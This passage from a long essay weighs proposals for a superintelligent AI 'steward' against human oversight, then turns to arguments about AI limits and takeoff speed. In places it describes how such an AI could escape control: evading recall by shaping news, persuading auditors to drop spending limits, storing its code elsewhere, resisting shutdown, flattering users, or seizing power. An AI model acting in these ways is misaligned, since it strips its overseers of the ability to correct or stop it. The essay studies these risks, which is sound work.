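People would want some evidence about a steward before giving it power. Bostrom suggests that a genie or sovereign could describe its plans before acting. Grace doubts that such a preview would catch the most serious mistakes. A plan for the whole future has far too many consequences for a person to read, so the AI would have to choose which ones to mention. If a plan had a million consequences and the AI described the 100 it thought most likely to bother you, you would notice a fault only if it was among the 100. A preview can therefore reveal consequences the AI suspects you might dislike, but not those it overlooks because it misunderstands your values.

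Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This could prevent a terrible mistake, but a judge with today's values might also reject a better world. If Americans of 1800 had seen the year 2000, many would have been appalled by interracial marriage, and even some opponents of slavery might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea. Yudkowsky thinks something about a good future is bound to horrify us too. He leaves open whether to appoint a judge, but says nobody should set the AI irrevocably going until it has proved better than its programmers at checking such systems.

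Neyman is mainly concerned with whether rival countries could trust the same AI. He proposes that they first agree on a written statement of its duties, then open the training process to each other's inspectors so that nobody could insert a back door. He hopes for a process that the countries trust "mostly but not entirely". Inspectors could confirm that the builders trained the AI on the agreed text, but not that the AI had understood it as intended.

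A superintelligent steward's track record would help people judge some of its claims. If the steward told a city's residents that an injection did not affect fertility, they could test the claim in a trial. After a few hundred correct claims of this kind, they would have good reason to believe the next one. They would have much less reason to believe a claim that their great-grandchildren would approve of abolishing the city council, because nobody could test it in time. A record compiled while humans could still switch the AI off might also be a poor guide to what it would do once they couldn't.

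The difference in intelligence makes it harder for people to tell whether a superintelligence is following its instructions. When critics asked Goertzel how his AI nanny would notice someone building a smarter AI, he compared it to a friendly, highly intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. The supervisor would probably notice what the chimpanzees were doing, but they would have no idea whether she was following her instructions.

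### Whether people could undo a mistake

Yudkowsky wants extrapolated volition to correct itself. If people would later regret something the AI was doing, it should stop now, and if they wouldn't want it to exist, it should replace itself or shut down. This would correct many mistakes about what is good for people, but not a mistake in the extrapolation itself. An AI that wrongly concluded that people would come to love its plans could also wrongly conclude that they would not want it to shut down. As a partial answer, Yudkowsky proposes that when people's wishes are too unpredictable or muddled, a young AI should leave the problem and call a programmer, or switch itself off, rather than guess. This works only if the AI can tell when it is confused.

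The nanny has a similar weakness. Its makers would give it a strong inhibition against changing its goals, so they couldn't easily correct a goal they had stated badly. Goertzel proposes instructing it to keep an open mind when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its instructions. He concedes that it might misread this instruction too, and asks only whether the risk is smaller than the risks of the alternatives.

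Goertzel's 200-year limit offers less protection than it seems to, because the nanny would then hand power to a more intelligent AI, not to people. He hopes that humanity will have used the time to work out what should come next. But after 200 years, nobody would remember governing without the nanny. To take power back, a society would need judges, engineers and officials who had practised doing the work themselves, and 200 years of good service would give people little reason to train them. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel's journal paper on the same idea, also considers an AI that holds off superintelligence forever.

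Neyman would allow the major powers to change the night watchman's duties or retire it, but only by consensus. He thinks either step should be difficult, because an AI that one angry government could dismiss would not keep the peace for long. But requiring consensus could make dismissal too difficult. If five major powers each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing to retire the AI, the chance that all five would agree would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

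Even a narrow steward might have lasting effects. One reader of Neyman's proposal noted that countries bargain today knowing that war is the last resort. If an AI rules out war, the outcome of every negotiation depends on what happens when talks fail. For land on Earth, the default could be that everyone keeps what they have. Nobody owns the rest of the galaxy, so the AI's designers would have to choose a rule, and whoever did well under it would have an advantage forever. Neyman wants the AI to block early claims to space. He compares such claims to an imaginary treaty from 1700 in which England gave up Canada in exchange for the Milky Way. Nobody would consider that treaty binding today.

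A cautious steward could do less damage by trying a policy in one place, seeing how people reacted and asking for their approval before going further. In the city, it could offer the injection to volunteers in one district for a year. But an AI whose job was to stop a fast-moving attack might not have time for such trials.

### Whether its values would change

Critics often say that absolute power would corrupt an AI steward as it corrupts people. Goertzel replies that this corruption comes from human psychology, not from intelligence in general. Unlike people, an AI could be built to pursue a fixed set of goals, and he sees no reason why such an AI would become greedy. He also thinks Steve Omohundro's argument that AI would seek resources and power applies mainly to systems that compete with rivals of similar strength, and the AI nanny would have no such rivals.

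This is a good reply to the claim that AI would drift for human reasons, but it assumes that the makers can give an AI exactly the goals they intend. *Nanny AI*, a short wiki entry on the proposal, records an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making a nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a benevolent superintelligence. If so, the nanny loses its main attraction, that people could build it sooner.

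Time makes the standard very demanding. If *p* is the chance in any year that a steward's values go badly wrong, and the years are independent, the chance that it stays trustworthy for 200 years is

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰

With *p* at 1%, this is about 13%, rising to about 82% with *p* at 0.1%. To be 99% sure of the whole period, people would need *p* to be about one in 20,000. The yearly risk may well fall if the steward proves stable early on, and it may rise whenever the steward redesigns itself.

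The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy believes that nobody can meet a standard like this. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his argument from a podcast interview. He compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. Such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a century or more, while the software changed itself and dealt with hostile people. The software could also store parts of its code elsewhere, where no proof about the original program would apply. Yampolskiy is right that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. But people accept many arrangements without a guarantee, including governments with nuclear weapons, so his argument counts against a steward only if having one is riskier than doing without.

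The designs differ in how they let the AI change. Goertzel forbids his nanny to increase its intelligence quickly, which should keep it stable but could leave it unable to stop a cleverer rival. Neyman wants the night watchman to keep improving itself so that it can safely let other AI improve too, but each improvement could also change its values. An AI guided by extrapolated volition is supposed to change as people do. After a few centuries, the people it governs might find it very hard to tell whether it had followed their moral growth or caused it.

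### A kind master

In Philip Pettit's republican idea of freedom, power over others is domination even if it is never used. This is an objection even to a superintelligent steward that never made a mistake. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all his life, but only with the master's permission. Pettit also gives the example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband indulges her in almost everything. She is still not free, because law and custom let him refuse her whenever he wants.

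Yudkowsky denies that his design would give people a master. He says that humanity would never hand its destiny to an external god, because the AI would act on humanity's own wishes. As people became wiser, their decisions would increasingly match their volitions, until their direct votes settled everything. Pettit accepts laws that the people living under them control, and he does not think that all power dominates. But this AI would act on predictions of what better-informed versions of people would want, so living people could not control it by giving it instructions. The city's residents would learn that they had voted for the ban but that their volition was against it, and they could do nothing about this except become the people the AI had predicted.

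Yudkowsky would not let a human act this way. He says people should accept a friend's disagreement once the friend has heard the argument, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow a person's volition while that person protests. He thinks humans need these precautions because they are bad at predicting each other's deeper wishes and too fond of meddling, and that an AI needs different ones. An AI that predicted more accurately and meddled less would make fewer mistakes, but that does not answer Pettit's objection, which is to power that its subjects cannot check.

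A right to leave the steward's territory could give people a wide choice of how to live without making them free in Pettit's sense. Those who left would still be under its power, because a steward that prevents dangerous AI has to do so everywhere. If it left any place alone, someone could build a rival there. The most it could offer is a region where it interfered only to stop catastrophes, and it would still decide what counted as a catastrophe.

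A right to recall the steward is more promising, provided that the steward can't prevent people from using it. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021) proposes that every device should have a feature that can wipe out any superintelligence running on it, and that such an AI should be subject to the law. With such a feature, people and the steward would hold power over each other. People would also need honest information about how the steward was doing, because a steward that wrote most of the news could win every vote on its own future without interfering with the feature. And they would need a way to live without the steward, because they would have little choice in a vote to dismiss it if nothing else could run the hospitals.

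Recall also makes a steward less useful. If a bare majority could switch it off, a demagogue or a hostile state could leave the world unprotected. Neyman suggests that only the major powers, acting together, could switch it off, but then most people would have no say. A recall that ordinary citizens could use would answer much of Pettit's objection, but it would make the AI more like a very powerful public official than the wise guardian some supporters want.

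Consent is another difficulty. Paolo Benanti, in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, argues that nobody should develop superintelligence without clear public consent and broad scientific agreement that it can be controlled. But even if the whole world voted for a nanny, most of the people who lived under it during its 200 years would have been born after the vote and had no say in it.

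### Keeping AI subordinate

Benanti, a Franciscan monk who advises the Vatican on AI, rejects stewardship altogether. He wants AI to remain a tool and never become a master, and he thinks only humans should decide to take a life or deprive anyone of liberty. An AI that kept the peace by force would have to make such decisions all the time.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has a commercial programme with a similar aim, which he calls "humanist superintelligence". In Business & Finance's *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2026), he writes that advanced AI must remain "unequivocally subordinate to humanity". He wants Microsoft to build systems that are superintelligent in one field, such as medical diagnosis or clean energy, and to avoid any that can endlessly improve themselves and choose their own purposes. Such a system might invent the heart injection and explain its effects.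 The city could then ban it, and the AI would have no further part.

OpenAI's proposal to keep people in control and Amodei's defence of self-determination take a similar position. Company statements are weak evidence of what companies will do under pressure from rivals, or of what their employees believe. The AI builder who talked to Teslo was prepared to accept a benevolent ruler as second best. Still, anyone at these companies who set out to build a steward would be going against their leaders' public statements.

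Subordinating an AI to humanity also has problems. Humanity has no office that could issue instructions, so in practice the AI would be subordinate to a company, a government or a customer. A commenter on Grace's summary worried about a narcissistic ruler in charge of an obedient superintelligence, and thought this was a reason to give the AI enough independence to refuse a genocidal command. An AI that can refuse some commands is a little like a steward, because it has the final say on certain matters, though only by declining to act. This seems much less dangerous than an AI that can impose its will, and designers could allow an AI to refuse commands without giving it any authority to rule.

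Human oversight is also slow. Grace notes that if people had to understand every important decision, closely supervised AI might be unable to compete with AI that acted alone. Specialised systems may avoid some of this pressure, since a doctor can check a diagnosis without following every step that led to it. But using specialised systems would not stop someone else from building the general, self-improving AI that Suleyman wants everyone to avoid. Governments would have to enforce limits, and if they could do so reliably, one of the main arguments for a nanny or night watchman would no longer apply.

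Suleyman admits that nobody yet has reassuring answers about how to contain or align such systems. This is a worse problem for stewardship than for his programme, because people would at least have kept the authority to withdraw a subordinate system if it turned out to have the wrong values.

### Trusting present systems with more authority

A steward would need to be willing to tell people things they don't want to hear. The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues found that Claude occasionally confirmed users' delusions, and that users tended to like potentially harmful conversations. If a company trained a steward on people's approval, the steward might learn to agree with the city's residents that the injection made them infertile. Training it to ignore their approval would remove one of the few ways they had of influencing it. Severe cases were rare in the study, but a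 steward would affect everyone, and one bad judgement about a vaccine or a war could do more harm than millions of bad conversations.

A better result would be only partly reassuring, because good behaviour as an adviser doesn't show how an AI would behave with an army of robots. Koçak and colleagues found a similar gap between present evidence and future risk when they used language models to analyse arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks fears of catastrophe are overstated. Both men agree about what current AI can do and consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

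LeCun expects AI to progress gradually and people to develop countermeasures as problems appear. If he is right, people could give AI authority over one limited task at a time, such as running a hospital's supply of medicines, and take it back if something went wrong. The results of each step would help them judge whether the next was safe. But if Yampolskiy is right that there would be no second chance, this approach works only until AI becomes capable enough to stop people from taking the authority back, and nobody knows how to recognise that point in advance.

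## The view that limits on intelligence will keep humans relevant

Giving AI authority one task at a time would be far safer if AI never became capable enough to stop people from taking that authority back. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why they do not expect AI to become that capable in any future that people can usefully plan for. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to matter as much as those did, but to take decades to do so, with people and organisations mostly in control of it.

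Theirs is the best-known argument that people will stay relevant, meaning that the systems that run the world will need them or have to give them a say. Other arguments rely on limits that would hold for any mind. Experiments take time, for example, and nobody can predict some events far ahead. But a limit can slow AI down without making people necessary. An AI would have to wait weeks for concrete to harden, just as people would, but the wait wouldn't make it need their help.

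### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the effects of AI will depend much less on intelligence than on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have almost the same brains as people who lived before farming, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who have AI tools, and they see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than those people. They call the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

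They expect few real-world tasks to be like chess, where a person working with a program can hardly do better than play the moves it suggests, because the game rewards long, fast calculation. Where a task does need superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole system.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, discuss the worry that intelligence has no single scale on which AI could exceed us. They mention Bostrom's answer, which defines superintelligence by speed. A being that had ordinary human thoughts a trillion times faster would surpass us even if intelligence is many different abilities. They add that AI might not need to surpass us to be dangerous. Millions of AIs at about human level, running much of the economy and many weapons, could come into conflict with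 people and destroy them. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because if human power comes from many minds sharing knowledge and tools, a large population of AIs could become powerful in the same way.

### Why adoption might take decades

Even a very capable AI changes little until people put it to use. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan divides AI's path to having an effect into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, people start using the products, and organisations rearrange themselves to take advantage of them. He thinks the last stage takes decades and has not really started, even in software engineering. Factory owners gained little at first when they replaced their steam engines with electric generators. It took them 40 years to learn to put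 power wherever they needed it, lay out the factory around an assembly line, and train and hire workers differently.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, the tool missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which helps identify cases in old records but comes too late to warn the doctor.

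Many people also have access to AI without using it much. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a 2025 guide to their argument in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that fewer than 1% of users used ChatGPT's "thinking" models on any given day, almost a year after the models came out. Both findings are already old by the standards of AI.

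In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) discuss a profession where AI is especially capable. They describe knowledge work as a sandwich, in which people decide what to do, execute it and deliver the result. AI compresses the middle layer, but they argue that better capabilities alone will not automate the other two. If a hospital wants new booking software, people still have to find out what the nurses need and answer for the software when it fails. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is already enough evidence to reject the prediction that companies will lay off huge numbers of workers once AI crosses some threshold of ability.

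*AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Electricity took a long time to transform factories, partly because people had to invent the assembly line. One difference is that a superintelligence could plan the new arrangement itself, and new firms could adopt it from the start. If Dean Ball's automated firm could undersell its rivals, it would not have to persuade their managers to change anything.

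Slow adoption does not refute Kulveit and colleagues either, because the gradual loss of human influence they describe could itself take decades. A slower process would give people more time to respond, but it would not make them any more needed at the end.

### Limiting what AI may do

More capable AI could gain more power and then use it against people. Alignment researchers mostly try to prevent that use. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep AI from gaining the power, by restricting what each system can affect.

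Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action an AI takes, because the person would end up approving everything without looking, or the company would lose to a less careful competitor. They prefer methods that engineers already use for other systems. A hospital that lets an AI order its medicines, for example, could give it access only to the ordering system, halt it automatically if a day's spending passed a limit, let staff cancel orders, and have an auditor check a sample every month. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of specifying tasks for AI and supervising its work, much as many factory workers now monitor machines that do what people used to do by hand.

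They also expect the market to reward companies that control their AI well. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and did best. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, which had a reputation for neglecting safety, had to sell its self-driving unit.

Cars are a favourable example, because a crash happens in public, harms only a few people and leaves a regulator free to act. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, although armies may have the strongest reasons to remove human checks. Narayanan and Kapoor's methods also assume that the AI can't get round the spending limit or persuade the auditor to ignore it.

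They think many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. But they admit in the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself, and Narayanan claims in his lecture only that the framework is right until some such discontinuity. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's but without superintelligence, and say they do not know what comes after it. This leaves open what would happen to people if a superintelligence did exist.

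### How much an advantage in intelligence is worth

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, asks what an AI somewhat more capable than the best human could do with its advantage. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because of other people's discoveries and the banks and communications that let him benefit from them.

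If Grace is right, a machine twice as clever as any human could only buy a larger share of the technology that everyone else uses, and would not have technology twice as good. She points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

Even among people, intelligence is only one advantage. Grace cites a rough estimate that someone with an IQ of 130 earns $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Money, allies and legal rights also help, and an AI might have none of them. If its owners kept everything it earned, good work would not make it richer. People might also refuse to give it an important job because they had no way to check its goals.

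People may be too similar for differences in IQ to show what intelligence can do, though Grace doubts this because the gap between mediocre and excellent human performance is often large. In chess, computers reached amateur strength in the 1950s and only reached the level of the world champion in 1997. But they have kept improving, and today a good program on a phone would beat any grandmaster.

Some tasks leave little room for improvement, or "headroom". Nobody can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, and a superintelligence could not design a fork much better than existing ones. In contests, one side's gain may cancel the other's. If a brilliant AI prosecutor faces a brilliant AI defence lawyer, the verdicts may be much the same as before. But the gains cancel only if both sides have AI. Humans competing against AI would be at a disadvantage, like a defendant who couldn't afford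 a lawyer.

The story of Alice and Bob is persuasive about a single mind slightly cleverer than ours, but much less so about superintelligence, which by definition exceeds human organisations as well. A company with an AI as capable as a good engineer might run a hundred thousand copies of it, as many workers as the Manhattan Project had, and each copy could share what it learned with all the others. Grace guesses that AI would be better than people at coordinating and at drawing on humanity's knowledge, and that there is a lot of room overall to exceed human abilities. Her arguments mostly count against a sudden takeover by the first AI to surpass a human, and she accepts that AI might take power later.

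### What fast thinking cannot hurry

Thinking speed is how fast an AI reasons in clock time, which is different from how fast AI improves. An AI that thought a thousand times as fast as a person could do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. But a four-month wait for wheat to ripen would seem to it to last more than 300 years.

Amdahl's law shows how such waiting limits a whole project. The computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward the argument in 1967 to explain why adding more processors speeds up a program only so far. If thinking takes a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

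1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

Suppose a company takes ten years to develop a new alloy, eight of them spent thinking and two spent waiting for physical tests. Then *p* is 0.8.

| Speed of thought | Thinking | Waiting | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 8 years | 2 years | 10 years |
| 10 times faster | About 10 months | 2 years | 3.6 times faster |
| 1,000 times faster | 3 days | 2 years | Almost 5 times faster |
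| Infinitely fast | None | 2 years | 5 times faster |

Even infinitely fast thought would make the ten-year project only five times faster, because two of those years are spent waiting for physical processes. But a fivefold speedup is large, and the waiting could be shortened. With better planning, the company could run tests in parallel and skip those whose results it could calculate. If this cut the waiting to six months, the maximum speedup would rise from five times to twenty.

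Amdahl's law implies that slow tests would limit how quickly an AI could make progress, but it doesn't imply that humans would be needed for those tests. People would stay relevant if the tests required physical work that robots couldn't do, or if they required human permission and the AI respected a refusal.

### Whether better thinking needs fewer experiments

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei discusses the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much a little more intelligence adds when other things are scarce. He lists five factors that limit these returns:

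- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and machines take time to move.
- Some questions need data that nobody has. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but few new measurements with which to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict well.
- People set limits through laws, habits and a reluctance to change.
- Physical laws rule out some things completely, such as travelling faster than light.

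Amodei thinks these factors will greatly restrict AI at first, but that it will get around many of them over time. He predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, treat forecasts like this as typical of people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. This is a little unfair to Amodei, whose forecast already allows for the obstacles he lists.

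His main reply is that better thinking needs fewer and quicker experiments. He argues that clinical trials take so long partly because many drugs barely work, which makes their effects hard to detect. A standard formula supports him. To have a good chance of detecting a drug's effect, a trial that compares two groups needs roughly

16 / *d*²

patients in each group, where *d* is the size of the effect divided by the normal variation between patients (the standard deviation). A weak drug with a *d* of 0.2 needs 400 patients in each group. A drug four times as effective needs only 25. But if the trial has to show whether patients are still alive after five years, it will take five years with either drug, unless some earlier sign reliably predicts survival.

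Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials could be faster. They treat finding a bottleneck as a first step, and ask whether researchers could test more by computer simulation and whether regulators could change their procedures. If such changes succeed, this limit on AI will weaken.

Yudkowsky has made a much more extreme claim. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, he suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. But it couldn't yet know that general relativity was correct, because Newton's theory would fit the same three frames. Physicists needed far more precise observations, such as those of Mercury's orbit, to prefer Einstein's theory. A better mind can learn more from each observation, but it is still limited by the information the observation contains.

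Narayanan and Kapoor add that learning about medicines or economic policy may require experiments on people, and that societies should not let AI developers expand such experiments quickly. Control over them would give people real influence over an AI that obeyed the law, but an AI that had seized power could experiment on whomever it liked.

### Prediction and steering

Grace doubts that AI could forecast the weather much further ahead than people can. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in measuring its present state grow exponentially. Suppose that errors double every two days. If *e* is the initial error and *E* is the largest error that leaves a forecast useful, the forecast is useful for

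*T* = 2 × log₂(*E* / *e*) days

Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by 2 × log₂(1,000), or about 20 days. Another thousandfold improvement adds only 20 more. The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict, since errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that human affairs have similar limits. They predict that AI will not forecast events such as elections meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software. The writer Scott Alexander objected that there is no reason to think evolution on the African savanna made humans as good as possible at forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the AI as Normal Technology guide that they meant people with training, data and tools, and that forecasting, unlike chess, doesn't benefit from enormous amounts of computation. But if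 the human team relies heavily on AI, a tie with AI alone would not show that the humans are needed.

An AI also doesn't have to predict an outcome far in advance to bring it about. A cyclist can't say exactly how she will be leaning a minute from now, but she stays upright by correcting each wobble. Suppose the weather's deviation from a desired course doubled every two days, and someone could measure it and reduce it to its original size that often. The deviation would never more than double, and a two-day forecast would always be enough.

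Amodei's example of an unpredictable system is three bodies moving under each other's gravity. Engineers have steered a spacecraft through such a system. In the 1980s, NASA sent ISEE-3 to a comet with the little fuel it had left. The combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun made the spacecraft's path so sensitive that small bursts of its engines could change it greatly.

Steering a system requires frequent measurements and enough force to change its course. Nobody has enough force to steer a hurricane, for example. But a superintelligence that influenced the news, prices and the police would have many ways to steer a society. It could keep getting governments it liked without knowing who would win an election in 20 years. It could also choose plans that needed little foresight, as a city does when it builds a sea wall without predicting the year of the next flood. The limits of prediction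 would therefore protect people mostly while AI had little control over what it was trying to predict.

### The physical limits of computation

Physics also limits how much any computer can do. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which would be enough for

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹

erasures a second. Estimates of how much computing the brain does vary enormously, but 10¹⁵ operations a second is a common one. Even if each operation meant erasing a thousand bits, a computer at the physical limit could do nearly 7,000 times as much as the brain with the same power.

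Unlike a human brain, a computer doesn't have to run on 20 watts or fit inside a skull. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains, and signals travel more than a million times faster in optical fibre than in nerves. An AI could be far more capable than people and still be nowhere near the limits on intelligence.

Some problems remain hard for any computer. If adding one stop to a delivery route doubled the work of finding the shortest route, a million times more computing power would allow for only about 20 more stops. But to make human route planners unnecessary, an AI would only have to find shorter routes than they do, even if it never found the shortest one.

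### The record of 2025 and 2026

AI has recently passed several tests designed to be very hard. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar environments that humans can solve completely. The best score was about 0.5% in March 2026. Six months later, the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported 62.7% under standard conditions, and 99.9% with extra features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's context.

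These results are evidence against an early stall in AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor never predicted. They expect capabilities to keep growing but deny that benchmarks measure usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam in 2023, but this showed little about whether it could practise law, because exams favour knowledge that is easy to test. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers that AI agents produced in open-ended tests. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but the team had only two case studies and plans to repeat the tests with better models.

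Predictions of rapid change in the physical world have often failed. Mounk gives one example, though only an anecdote, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. He remembers someone now famous in Silicon Valley pointing at a green field in 2017 and saying that robots would be building skyscrapers there within 18 months. That did not happen, and California still has a housing crisis.

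The evidence on persuasion is worse for Narayanan and Kapoor. They suggested that humans are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be, and predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

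The study does not strictly refute the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people often give to charity willingly, so a donation doesn't show that AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. But the study shows that professional persuaders were well below the limit of persuasion, even where persuasion cost people money. It also makes human supervision look less secure, because supervisors can be persuaded without acting against their interests. For example, an auditor might sincerely come to believe that the spending limit was a mistake.

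Recent data on software fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account much better. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what this gap could mean. Suppose that coding became 2.8 times as fast and everything else took as long as before. Releases would rise by 30% if coding had originally taken about 36% of the work. Infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only

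1 / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.56

or 56%. The calculation is crude, because more coding activity is not the same as faster coding, and some of the extra code may have been worthless. It also treats the other 64% as work that AI can't speed up. That would be true if deciding what to build and delivering it resist automation in the way Narayanan and Kapoor claim. If AI learned to do that work too, the limit would disappear.

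The lack of extra downloads may reflect a different limit, the time people have to try new programs. More code can't overcome this as long as companies are making software for people to use. Some people who expect AI to do nearly all human work also count on demand from people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes their view that people would still take part in the economy, even if only as owners of capital and as consumers. They would still be relevant because businesses would need to sell them things, but only while they had money to spend and AI systems weren't better customers for each other.

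## How fast AI could improve once it does the research

Narayanan and Kapoor forecast slow change, but they admit that self-improving AI could upset their forecast, and AI companies are trying to build it. Better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI. If this acceleration sustained itself, it would cause an intelligence explosion, which might take AI from roughly human level to superintelligence within months. The same transition could take decades if the acceleration faded.

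### The debate over takeoff

The idea dates from the mid-1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

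His argument has a gap, because a better designer may face a harder problem. If AI becomes twice as good at research but the next improvement is twice as hard to find, progress does not speed up. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats this as the central question and illustrates it with a nuclear reactor. In a pile of uranium, each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. The reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to fewer than one new neutron, and grows if it leads to more than one. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942, the average was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few neutrons emerged late. If they had all emerged at once, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback process therefore depends on how long each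 round takes as well as on how much each round produces.

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes for AI:

- In a "fizzle", each improvement makes the next one smaller. Even millions of machines as able as John von Neumann would achieve little more than one, because people have already made the easy discoveries.
- In a "combustion", AI gradually does more of the world's research, and no single system matters much beside the whole economy.
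- In an "explosion", an AI rewrites its own software or takes over more computers. It becomes vastly more capable before anyone could build a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky favoured the explosion view. He argued that human evolution did not need exponentially more time for each gain in intelligence, and that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. He roughly attributed the combustion view to the economist Robin Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed that the description was fair. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson predicted that the world economy would come to double in between a month and a year. Doubling now takes more than 20 years, so this would be much faster, but the change would spread across the economy and give people some chance to react.

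Paul Christiano later became the leading defender of gradual takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his prediction that world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in one year. Doubling in four years is about 19% growth a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be much faster than world output has ever grown.

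Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that has almost as much effect. Most technologies developed this way, though nuclear weapons did not. His opponents point to chimpanzees, whose brains are fairly similar to ours but who have far less power. Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for being good at science, whereas companies try to make AI as useful as they can at every stage. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

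Gradual progress could also be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson. He expects AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. The article compares this progress to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

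So far, events have looked more like Christiano's account than Yudkowsky's. Companies have sold useful but limited AI for years, and several leading companies have had systems of similar ability. In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, a self-improving AI learned to predict the structure of proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely did this in 2020, although it was a narrow program that could not improve itself. These events are evidence against a superintelligence appearing with little warning, but nobody has yet observed what happens when AI takes over the last parts of AI research.

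### The feedback between software and research

Economists describe the process with a simple equation. Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing, and let *S* be research effort. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to

*S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

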